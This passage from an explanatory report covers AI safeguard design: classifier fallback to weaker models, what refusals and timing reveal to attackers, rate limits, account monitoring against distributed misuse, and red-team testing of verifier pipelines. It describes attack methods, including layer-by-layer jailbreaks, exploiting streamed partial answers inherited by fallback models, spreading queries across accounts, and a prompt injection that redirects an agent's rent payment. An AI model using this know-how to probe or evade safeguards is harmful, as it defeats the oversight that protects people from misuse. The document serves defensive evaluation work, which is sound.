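| Frontier AI development | Help with building competing AI models | Opus 5 answers, if the first model was Opus 5.5 |
| Reasoning extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Refusal |
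| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Not documented |

The routing also depends on which model received the request. Opus 5, for instance, doesn't hand over any biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field than Fable 5. The help page for Fable lists reasoning extraction among the requests that fall back, which conflicts with the newer developer documentation.

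Anthropic doesn't say why it refuses reasoning extraction outright instead of falling back to a second model. A likely reason is that someone collecting a model's reasoning to train a rival could also use the second model's reasoning. Honest developers often trigger the flag by instructing the model to write out its thinking before it answers. They can remove that instruction, which is simpler than using a fallback.

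Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps. If users turn it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers using Anthropic's API have to turn it on. They can accept the recommended model for each category or name up to three models, which the service tries in order. If all of them decline, the developer receives the last refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands. Both failures therefore end in a refusal, as they should in a capped series of retries.

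When a model hands part of a task to another model through a tool, that second call needs its own fallback setting, or it will end in a refusal if flagged. Developers can easily miss these refusals because they arrive as successful responses, which ordinary error monitoring ignores. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert on the gap between them.

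The administrator can see from the label that she may want to check the answer more carefully, but an attacker can also see from it that a classifier was triggered. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a June 2026 statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the company called this the wrong trade-off. It said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones had let it launch sooner and with few false alarms.

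### Why a weaker model may answer

Developers who use a fallback accept that the second model may answer a request that the first model's classifier flagged as dangerous. Their justification is that the second model can give an attacker less help. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and can't assist a malicious user as much.

Handing off a request also helps only if the second model's checks are looser than the first's. If both models used the same classifier with the same threshold, the second would usually reject whatever the first had rejected. This may explain why Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model's cybersecurity safeguards match Fable 5's, except that they allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 4.8 can still refuse under its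 own safeguards, but Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities.

Invented numbers show how much depends on each part. Suppose attackers send 1,000 dangerous requests, and the first model's classifier flags 950 of them. The fallback model gives a harmful answer to 10% of those, or 95, and each such answer is a fifth as useful to the attacker as one from the first model. The total harm equals that of 19 answers from the first model. If the two models were equally capable, it would equal 95. It would also equal 95 if the fallback model stayed weak but gave harmful answers to half of the flagged requests instead of a tenth. An operator therefore has to measure both the capability gap and how often the second model's safeguards fail. (Usefulness doesn't really add up like this. Many weak answers may never amount to a working weapon, or one may be enough.)

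Much of this harm could occur without Anthropic's fallback, because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are also available directly and an attacker can send them the same request. As long as the fallback model receives only what a user could have sent it anyway, the automatic switch mainly saves the attacker some trouble. An operator whose fallback model isn't otherwise available to the public has to count all of its harmful answers as harm caused by the design.

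### A capability gap that moves

Most of the evidence for the gap comes from Anthropic's own tests. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests where its classifiers trigger, and about the same as Mythos 5 on the others. The switch therefore removes the extra capability when the classifier recognises the subject. These results don't show what happens when an attacker disguises the subject, because a request that the classifier misses stays with the stronger model.

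The capability gap in cybersecurity is fairly well documented. Anthropic found that Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity tasks but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds. The gap with Mythos 5 is even larger when Opus 4.8 is the fallback.

The fallback model for biology requests has become stronger. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, these requests went to Opus 4.8, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). They now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better at biology than Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is still less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Its system card makes the weaker claim that the chemical and biological risk from Opus 5 does not exceed the risk from Mythos 5. That would be true even if the two models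 were equally dangerous, so the argument for the fallback depends on the difference in long research tasks.

A new release can also quickly close the capability gap between the fallback model and the model it replaces. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can rediscover. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them, while Opus 5.5, from the less capable family, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Mythos 5.2 then reached 89.6%. An operator who always fell back to the newest model in the less capable family could therefore hand a request to a model as capable as the one the operator was protecting a few months earlier. Anthropic avoids this in cybersecurity by keeping Opus 4.8 as the fallback, even for Fable 5.2.

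### What the second model inherits

The fallback model receives the original request, including earlier turns and attached files, so any attack in the request is still present. The attack may fail on a model it wasn't written for.

Developers who write their own retry logic also have a financial reason to leave the attack in place. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again on another model. To receive it, the developer must resend the conversation unchanged, or with only the interrupted answer added at the end. A service that rewrites the request to remove an attacker's framing therefore loses the credit.

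If the classifier stops the first model before it writes anything, there is no draft to pass on. If the classifier stops the model midway, what happens to the partial answer depends on whether the service was streaming it.

| Passed to the fallback model | Streamed reply, stopped midway | Non-streamed reply, stopped midway |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, earlier turns and files | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the partial answer | Yes | No |
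| First model's reasoning and tool calls from that answer | No | No |

In a streamed reply, the user has already read the beginning, so the fallback model continues from where the first model stopped, and a marker in the response shows where the switch happened. In a non-streamed reply, the service discards the first model's partial text, and the fallback model answers from the beginning.

The streamed version weakens the argument that an attacker gains nothing beyond direct access to the weaker model. Bricken and colleagues note that developers normally can't supply the opening of Opus 4.8's answer for it to continue. Anthropic makes an exception after a mid-stream block. The fallback model then works from text that the stronger model wrote and a classifier flagged, which the attacker couldn't normally have supplied as the opening of its answer.

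If the weaker model receives a partial answer, the stronger model may already have done the hardest part, such as choosing an approach, and left only routine details. The weaker model may also be less likely to refuse when it continues an answer than when it starts from the question. Xu and colleagues deleted flagged steps for a similar reason.

Several things limit the danger. The fallback model doesn't receive the first model's reasoning, and the classifier may stop the answer before it contains anything useful. The fallback model's safeguards also apply, and for Opus 5 these cover everything the model reads, which should include the inherited text. Neither Anthropic's nor AWS's documentation mentions anyone exploiting the carry-over, but product documentation wouldn't usually include such a report.

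An operator can measure the effect by running the same attacks in both modes and comparing the cases where the classifier stops the first model midway. The partial text is the main difference between the modes, so a higher share of harmful answers in the streamed mode would suggest that this text leads the second model to produce harmful content. The comparison should cover only what the second model writes, since the streamed reply also contains the first model's partial text.

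Anthropic also gives developers general advice to treat any partial output from a refused request as incomplete and discard it. This seems to conflict with a fallback that builds on the same output, since a developer who followed the advice after a streamed fallback would delete the first part of the finished answer. The two are compatible if the advice applies only to refusals that no other model takes over, but the documentation doesn't say so. After a streamed fallback, Anthropic tells developers to keep the text from both models when they send the conversation back for the next turn, so the flagged fragment can remain in context long after the switch.

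For subjects where it is a concern that the fallback model would inherit a partial answer, it is safer to turn off streaming, or to discard the partial answer and send the fallback model only the original request. Turning off streaming makes every user wait for a complete answer. Discarding the partial answer affects only users whose answers a classifier interrupts, but they will already have seen the discarded text.

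### Why the conversation stays on the fallback model

The administrator's next question may be harmless, but the conversation still contains her first question and the log file. Because the classifiers check everything the model reads, sending the conversation back to Fable would probably trigger the same flag. Resending a refused request to the same model usually fails for the same reason. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to keep using the fallback model for the rest of the conversation.

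Anthropic's service automatically keeps a conversation on the fallback model, a feature it calls sticky routing. When a fallback model has answered, the service stores that model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far. If a later request begins with the same conversation and has fallback switched on, it goes straight to the fallback model. The record doesn't include the messages themselves, lasts about an hour, and applies only within the customer's organisation.

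After that hour, the next turn may go to the stronger model again, and the old content may trigger another flag. Anthropic warns developers that the stronger model could be tried again at any time, so sticky routing can't serve as a security barrier. The classifier still has to keep flagged content away from that model. Sticky routing is meant to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail.

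In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Switching back without changing anything may trigger another fallback, but editing the flagged message often helps. A user who wants the stronger model for an unrelated question can start a new conversation.

Sticky routing also makes the switch harder to see in a developer's logs. Later turns don't contain the handover marker, because the first model never ran. The response still includes the name of the model that answered, so a developer who logs it can count how many of a user's answers came from the weaker model.

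### The August 2026 biology update

A fallback inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does, so an operator may be tempted to accept more false alarms. Fable 5's original classifiers flagged almost every biology question, including everyday ones about health. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic replaced them with more selective ones in its own apps and on its developer platform. In the company's own testing across its products, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

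Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained the classifier on new data. People asking Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain a symptom should now have far fewer requests handed to Opus 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists benefit less.

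We can infer very little about robustness from the 85% figure. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests a day, of which five were harmful. The new classifier would flag 150 whether it still caught all five or missed them all. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful content and on research with dangerous uses, but it published neither a miss rate nor results from attacks on the new version with the announcement.

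The missing figures matter because the old classifier's breadth was a form of protection. It sent nearly all biology requests to the weaker model, so a dangerous request disguised as ordinary biology would have gone there too. With the narrower classifier, the same request may reach Fable 5. Better training could make up for this by teaching the classifier to tell disguised requests from ordinary ones, but only tests with disguised requests could show whether it did.

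Later versions of Fable have reduced fallbacks further. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and some would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. The system card also reports no evidence of a "critical" severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though testers may have found less severe ones.

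In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that blocks fell further with Fable 5.2. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the biology figures are comparable, about nine of every 100 fallbacks at Fable 5's launch would remain. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but the report gives no measurements of this.

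Some of the drop in cybersecurity blocks may reflect a change in what the classifier is meant to stop. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new model's cybersecurity safeguards are similar to those of Opus 5.5, whereas Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin. If the new margin is narrower, more borderline requests now reach the stronger model, even if the classifier recognises clearly harmful ones just as well.

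### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has used a similar fallback for Codex, its programming assistant. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as of June 2026, describes classifiers that look for suspicious activity and reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. As with Anthropic's labels, developers could see in their logs which model had answered.

Some of OpenAI's checks applied to accounts instead of individual requests. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies users' identities. Rerouting a whole account makes it harder for an attacker to return to the stronger model by rewording a request or starting a new conversation, but it also gives honest users weaker answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

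OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, in the version available in late November 2026, describes errors and suspensions for API developers instead of rerouting. It says that an organisation that sends too much suspicious traffic can temporarily lose access to the affected models. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed reply. The document doesn't describe another model continuing the interrupted text. OpenAI says Codex has different safeguards, so this doesn't settle whether Codex still reroutes requests to a weaker model.

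OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra introduced another response to a flag. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API will stop. Astra's safeguards are meant to catch both malicious users and actions the model takes without permission. User review can help with unauthorised actions, including those caused by instructions hidden in a document. It offers no protection when the user is the attacker, so the service must still be able to refuse the request or hand it to a model that can do less harm.

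## What repeated attempts reveal, and how operators limit it

Users can usually tell when a service has refused a request or handed it to a weaker model. This lets honest users rephrase their questions, but it also helps attackers plan their next attempt. Over many attempts, an attacker who learns from each result can have a higher chance of success than one who doesn't.

### What a rejection gives away

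Any refusal shows that some check blocked the exchange. Its wording may also show which one, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from a filter's fixed message. If the service streams its answers, the point where the text stops shows roughly what triggered the verifier. When the service refuses one of two nearly identical requests and answers the other, the attacker learns that the small difference mattered.

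Regeneration can reveal more. In the earlier example, the verifier rejected a draft about topic T because it covered a forbidden part, B. If the service streams that draft and then replaces it with one that omits B, the user can compare the two and see that B caused the rejection. The service can prevent this by never showing or mentioning the rejected draft. But then the administrator cleaning up the worm wouldn't know that a step was missing, and might believe her machines were clean.

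Information theory offers a rough way to compare these signals. If a response can take several forms with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in one response, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a service allows one draft per request and its verifier rejects 88.3% of an attacker's drafts, as in the earlier example. Showing only whether each draft passed reveals about 0.52 bits per attempt. If each refusal also named which of two equally likely layers rejected the draft, each attempt would reveal about 1.40 bits. Naming the subject would add almost nothing, since someone asking about biology already knows the subject. Bits don't measure how useful information is, but the comparison suggests operators have more reason to hide the layer than the subject.

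*STACK* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested a pipeline that checks both the prompt and the answer. The checks used a general model with a few worked examples in its prompt. This classifier outperformed the safety judge ShieldGemma across three attacks and two datasets, and it stopped every attack on one set of harmful queries. The researchers then attacked the layers one at a time and succeeded on 71% of that set. When they prepared this attack without access to the pipeline, it succeeded on 33%.

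FAR.AI's post *Layered AI defenses have holes* explains that the 71% assumes an attacker who knows which component blocked each request, and that a service could withhold this information. How much that would help is unknown, because the 33% result came from removing all access to the pipeline, not only this detail. The tests also allowed a false alarm rate of 15%, far more than most services could accept. A stricter limit would probably make the classifier miss more attacks.

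### Refusals that do not name the layer

An operator can hide which layer triggered a refusal by returning the same message for every check. Ordinary software can also leak information through its messages. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a March 2026 report that the team chat program Mattermost gave different error messages for private and nonexistent channels, which let members discover private channels they weren't authorized to know about.

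A uniform message also leaves honest users without an explanation. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hinders AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as payment systems. A verifier checks each action the agent proposes and sends the agent a message when it rejects one. The attacker can alter what the agent reads and can read the verifier's messages.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has added a different recipient to the notice. The verifier rejects the payment. If it returns a fixed refusal, the agent abandons the task. If the rejection message states the rule for approving a recipient, the attacker can forge the evidence that the rule requires. A safer message states that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment,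 and the attacker has no new condition to satisfy.

The team tested several kinds of message on 474 scenarios and gave the attacker five attempts at each.

| Verifier's message | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack | Honest tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanation with hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
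| Learned decisions and explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The hand-written rules barred the verifier from revealing how it detects attacks or suggesting a fix that an attacker could fake. Even so, explanations raised attack success by 9 percentage points over a fixed refusal, and completion of honest tasks under attack by only 1.5 points. For the learned version, the team repeatedly tested the verifier's written guidance against an attacker model that read every message, then revised it. When they hid the messages from the attacker during this process, the resulting guidance did no better than the hand-written rules, and 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

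The learned version also changed which actions the verifier rejected, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. A second experiment, with a stronger verifier, isolated that effect. With learned decisions and a fixed refusal message, the agent completed 60.1% of honest tasks under attack. Adding the learned explanations raised this to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%.

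These results come from a single training run and depend on the verifier having a trustworthy record of the user's request. Man and colleagues didn't compare message styles in jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so chatbot operators can't assume that learned explanations would be as safe for them.

### Uniform timing and withheld text

A uniform refusal message hides less if the checks take different amounts of time. A service can refuse a prompt faster than it can reject a finished answer. In a cascade, a slow response may show that the first classifier found the exchange suspicious. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a comparable flaw in the database software Apache Hive. Before the developers fixed it, an attacker could have recovered another user's cookie signature by measuring differences in how long Hive took to check signatures.

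A service can make every response take equally long only by making every user wait for the slowest check. With the filters that Xin and colleagues timed, users could wait seven seconds for a check that usually takes a fraction of a second. Delaying refusals until a normal answer would have arrived adds less waiting, because it affects only people who receive a refusal. There appears to be no published test of uniform timing for AI verifiers, so the argument for it rests on experience with other software.

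If a service holds back text until the verifier finishes, users can't see what the model had written when the verifier rejected it. The delay for honest users depends on what the service checks. The defence by Yin and colleagues checks the prompt while the model writes, and buffers the answer until the check finishes. In a test on only ten prompts, this added about 5% to the response time. The defence wrongly refused about 2% of harmless prompts. Users wait much longer if the verifier needs the whole answer.

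An attacker clearly can't read text that the service never releases, although Yin and colleagues didn't compare buffered answers with streamed ones.

But buffering doesn't always hide how far the answer got. When an Anthropic classifier stops a non-streamed answer midway and a fallback model takes over, the response still reports how many tokens the first model wrote. Anthropic charges for those tokens, so customers need the count to check their bills.

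### Limits and charges on repeated attempts

Operators can also limit how often someone can try. Anthropic counts refused requests towards a customer's rate limit, but a limit high enough for a busy company also gives an attacker many attempts. A separate limit on rejections would better distinguish attackers from busy companies.

Suppose an operator allows each account ten rejections a day. An honest user whose requests trigger false alarms 1% of the time would reach the limit after 1,000 requests on average, while the attacker in the earlier example would reach it after about 11. If each of the attacker's requests has a 1.8% chance of yielding a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 18% over 11 requests, compared with 60% over 50.

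This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly among honest users, but an administrator who asks about malware all day could use up her ten rejections in a morning. An operator could send her account for review instead of blocking it. Attackers can also open more accounts, which a per-account limit doesn't prevent.

Anthropic has also changed how it charges for refused requests. In early June 2026, it announced that API customers would no longer pay for a request refused before the model produced any output (Anthropic, 2026). By September it was charging for some of these refusals again, saying it aimed to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals over biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the categories where the company measures few false alarms. Early refusals over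 cybersecurity or general harms remain free. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already produced, whatever the category.

The charge for refused prompts is small. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, so 100,000 refused prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000. This could discourage someone with little money from running a large automated search, but not a well-funded group. Anthropic's documentation contains no evidence that the charge has reduced attacks.

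If a classifier flags an honest biologist's question and a fallback model answers it, the biologist pays for both the refusal and the answer. This can happen even when the false alarm rate is low, because Anthropic may count a block on a restricted topic as correct even if the person asking has a legitimate purpose.

### Monitoring accounts

A verifier that checks each exchange separately can't detect that someone has already been rejected many times. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., 2026) found that its automated search for a jailbreak triggered many flags, and it recommends monitoring requests in batches as well as individually.

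An operator can start by reviewing a single account's history. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a general model detected misuse better when it reviewed a user's most suspicious past prompts together. Its AUC (the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one) rose from 0.71 to 0.86, although attackers could still increase its false alarms. This monitoring works only if the operator can link the requests to one person, and it requires keeping a record of what people ask, including honest users' private medical or legal questions.

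An attacker can spread the work over many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who do this to collect a model's answers and train a copy. The study took weeks of real chatbot traffic and added 50 cooperating accounts that each sent about as many queries as a typical user. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics caught the simpler campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

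More careful campaigns often escaped detection. The test was also easier than real monitoring would be, because the cooperating accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Honest customers who run standard tests on a model from several accounts also look like a campaign, and they set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the campaigns did. Operators should therefore review the accounts after an alarm rather than close them automatically.

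Jailbreak attempts may be easier to group because many are aimed at the same forbidden answer, but a jailbreak can succeed with far fewer queries than training a copy requires. Khilar's results don't show which difference matters more.

### Verified access for professionals

Operators can loosen their checks for professionals whose identity they have confirmed. Anthropic does this for organisations that use Mythos, verifying them through schemes such as its Cyber Verification Program. A security company with this access should get fewer refusals, which reduces the pressure on Anthropic to loosen its safeguards for everyone else. Verification also makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after losing an account.

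Freelancers, students and small laboratories may not qualify for verified access, or may not want to hand over the information the operator requires. Someone who steals a verified account also gets its looser checks. The case for verified access rests on reasoning, since Anthropic hasn't published a test of how well its schemes keep attackers out.

### The labels that developers need

Anthropic usually labels a refusal with one of five policy areas, up from the three that Bricken and colleagues listed in June 2026. Developers use these labels to decide whether to change a prompt or send it to a fallback model. Without them, they would have to guess, and couldn't tell which kind of harmless request was causing most of the refusals.

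An attacker with a developer account receives the same labels. The policy area is of limited use to them because they already know what they asked for. But a label also shows that a classifier, not the model itself, flagged the exchange, and the token counts show whether this happened before or after the model began to write. These details reveal more than the policy area does about which layer intervened, and FAR.AI suggests withholding that information.

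A service can make developers less dependent on labels by choosing the fallback model itself, as Anthropic's default setting does. It could also report refusals by category once a day. Developers could then track false alarms, and attackers would find it harder to match a label to a particular attempt, but the report would not help anyone fix a single failed request quickly. Or the service could give detailed labels only to verified customers, which would leave new and small developers with the least help. None of these arrangements appears to have been tested against attackers in published work.

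Anthropic has mostly chosen openness. It stopped hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it now keeps its labels visible while discouraging repeated attempts with charges and rate limits. This is reasonable as long as the classifiers can resist people who know how they work. Concealment can't make up for a weak verifier, since even an unexplained refusal helps an attacker who can try often enough. For most services, a practical compromise is to tell developers the policy area but not which layer stopped the answer or where it stopped, and to release more detailed explanations only after testing them against an attacker who can read them.

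## Testing the whole pipeline and responding to a bypass

An operator who has chosen a verifier, a retry limit and a refusal message has to test the complete service, in the form customers will use, to find faults in how the parts work together. A good verifier achieves little if, for example, the service releases the last draft unchecked or hands the request to a fallback model that nobody has tested against attacks.

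### Deciding what counts as harm

The policy has to be written before testing starts, with examples of answers that the service should and shouldn't release. Otherwise graders will settle borderline cases after seeing the results. The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to turn each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent this. The institute also advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state any assumptions they make.

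A pipeline can release a harmful answer because its definition of harm was poor or because it failed to enforce a good one. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separated these causes by using an unambiguous definition, under which an answer was unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

The researchers trained three small open models to avoid the word "purple". With the better of two training methods, the models avoided it on every ordinary test question, including what colour red and blue make. Under attacks built with full access to the model, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of these attacks raised the avoidance rate to 100% on new attacks of the same kind, but the rate fell to between 0% and 9% when the researchers rebuilt the attacks against the retrained models.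 Rewording each prompt before the model received it stopped nearly all the original attacks, but only 10% to 38% of those designed to work despite the rewording.

An output check completely solves the toy problem of keeping a model from using a particular word, because ordinary software can search for that word. No comparable test exists for real harm. Kim and colleagues showed how misleading a perfect score can be by filtering five models' answers with the same tool that a toxicity benchmark uses for grading. Measured toxicity, which had ranged from 32% to 92% across the models, fell to zero, with no loss of accuracy on a set of reading-comprehension questions. The zero was guaranteed, because the filter had already removed every answer that the grader would have marked as toxic. A classifier from another benchmark, used as the filter instead, rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers to the reading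 questions.

An operator needs a grader that is independent of the verifier, preferably human reviewers who check a sample of the answers. The logs then help explain why the pipeline released each harmful answer.

| What the operator finds | What failed | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy allows the answer | The policy | Rewrite the rule and its examples |
| The policy forbids the answer, but the verifier passed it | The verifier's learned definition of harm | Retrain or replace the verifier, or give it more context |
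| The verifier rejected the answer, but the user received it | Enforcement | Fix the software that releases answers |

Retraining the classifier would not fix the last kind of failure, such as the software fault that let 128 extra tokens through in the trials by Sharma and colleagues.

### Scoring what the user receives

The main score should cover everything that reached the user, including any text streamed before the service cut off the answer. If a fallback model finished the answer, the grader should read both models' text together, because the two parts may be harmful only in combination.

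First drafts are worth keeping because they show whether the generator resisted the attack or the verifier stopped it. For each test, the operator should also record the number of drafts, the verdict on each, the versions of the models and verifier, and which model served the answer.

Suppose 1,000 attacks on a service with a fallback produce 40 harmful answers. If 35 came from the fallback model, the first model's classifier may be working well, and the fallback model's safeguards need fixing. A tester who doesn't record which model produced each answer could spend weeks improving the wrong part. Testers can also attack the wrong model by accident. A service like Anthropic's keeps a flagged conversation on the fallback model, so every later attempt in that conversation tests that weaker model.

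The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, GovAI researchers recommend that developers report results for each major configuration instead of once per model. The recommendation concerns biological misuse, but it applies equally to an operator whose website streams answers and whose API doesn't.

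### From single parts to the whole service

The AI Security Institute lists several ways developers can gather evidence that their safeguards work. They can have people attack the safeguards, separately or all together, run the safeguards on existing collections of prompts, or use AI to search for weaknesses. The institute also wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess the developers' own. Finally, developers should explain in writing why the results, together with a plan for regular retesting, satisfy the original requirements.

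Testing each part of the pipeline separately takes less work and makes faults easier to locate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and describes combining separate results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. The combined estimate can be wrong because an attack that gets past one check may be unusually likely to get past the next, so an operator can't simply multiply the miss rates. Even a small test of the complete pipeline can show whether the estimate is far off.

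Some of the testers must be free to adapt their attacks to the defences. In the purple experiments, two of the defences looked almost perfect until the researchers designed attacks for them. Adaptive testers should have at least what a real attacker would have, including the public documentation, the refusal messages and enough time to learn from them. If the pipeline regenerates answers, some testers should concentrate on the second draft. The operator also needs the model provider's permission, because the provider may mistake the test for misuse and suspend the account.

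Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of ordinary traffic. Collections of borderline requests are useful for finding weak spots, but they contain few of the plain questions that most people ask. Few designers of such a collection would have thought to include "What is protein?", but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the service switched to a weaker model in response to that question the day after Fable 5's launch.

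The sample has to be large, because even 10,000 ordinary requests give only a rough estimate. If a service wrongly refuses 10 of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A service that revises answers or uses a fallback should also count the honest users who received a worse answer than they would have without the verifier, because a count of refusals alone would miss them.

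### What the usual robustness figures hide

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful release. Suppose testers try 100 prompts ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate is 5% whether five prompts work every time or 50 prompts work once in ten tries. But a persistent attacker can get harmful answers to five of the prompts in the first case and 50 in the second. The operator should therefore also report the share of prompts that succeed at least once and how many times each prompt was tried.

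A discovery rate counts distinct weaknesses instead of successful attempts:

discovery rate = 1,000 × weaknesses found / queries sent.

Anthropic's January 2026 bounty found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 0.005 per thousand. This measure suits open-ended testing, where most queries are exploratory, but it makes a system look safer when attackers waste queries. If a skilled team finds two weaknesses in 4,000 queries and an automated tool finds ten in 200,000, the team's rate is 0.5 per thousand and the tool's is 0.05, although the tool found five times as many. The rate also depends on when testers count two similar attacks as one weakness.

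The number of hours to the first break is easier to relate to an attacker's effort. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Such a figure may leave out months spent building tools or practising on similar systems, and it does not measure how long the next break would take.

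The average time to a break is also misleading if it leaves out testers who never found one. Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours, and three succeed after 6, 15 and 30 hours. Those three average 17 hours, but this ignores the 280 hours the other seven spent without success. Dividing all 331 hours by the three breaks gives about 110 hours per break. This figure assumes that every tester had the same constant chance of success per hour, which is rarely true, but it is less misleading than the 17-hour average.

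None of these three measures reflects how dangerous the answers were or how many honest users the safeguards turned away, so a service that refused everything would score excellently on all of them.

### A test for inherited attacks

An operator can test whether an attack carries over into a second draft by running the same authorised set of attack prompts through the pipeline with zero, one and three retries. The operator does each run with retries twice, once keeping the rejected draft in the model's context and once discarding it. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the verifier, its threshold and the original prompt.

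To make the comparison fairer, every run should start from the same recorded first drafts, so that a lucky set can't favour one setting. The model should also receive the same short instruction before each retry, whether or not it sees the old draft. Xu and colleagues found that a safety reminder alone could greatly reduce attack success, so adding one to only some of the runs would distort the comparison. The verifier's comments should be left out of this comparison and tested separately.

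The invented results below come from 1,000 attack prompts and 10,000 ordinary requests.

| Setting | Attacks: harmful answer released | Attacks: harmless answer released | Attacks: refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 30 | 396 | 574 | 100 |
| One retry, draft discarded | 53 | 509 | 438 | 30 |
| One retry, draft kept | 87 | 680 | 233 | 20 |
| Three retries, draft discarded | 91 | 572 | 337 | 12 |
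| Three retries, draft kept | 131 | 806 | 63 | 8 |

When the service keeps the draft for one retry, it releases 87 harmful answers, compared with 53 when it discards the draft. Keeping the draft also reduces refusals, and many more attack prompts end in a harmless answer.

The second drafts explain why. Suppose the logs show these figures for the 574 prompts whose first draft the verifier rejected.

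| Second drafts | Harmful | Harmful and passed by the verifier | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft discarded | 460 | 23 | 5% |
| Draft kept | 287 | 57 | 20% |

With the old draft in context, the model removed the harm more often, but the verifier missed four times as large a share of the remaining harm, so more harm reached users.

In the discarded-draft run, 80% of the new answers were still harmful, so the attack also worked without the draft. To check whether the prompt was responsible, the operator can add a run that replaces it with a plain restatement of the same request. If only 60 of the 574 answers were then harmful, most of the harm in the earlier run came from the attacker's wording. The restatement must still ask for the forbidden part, or the number will fall because the request has changed.

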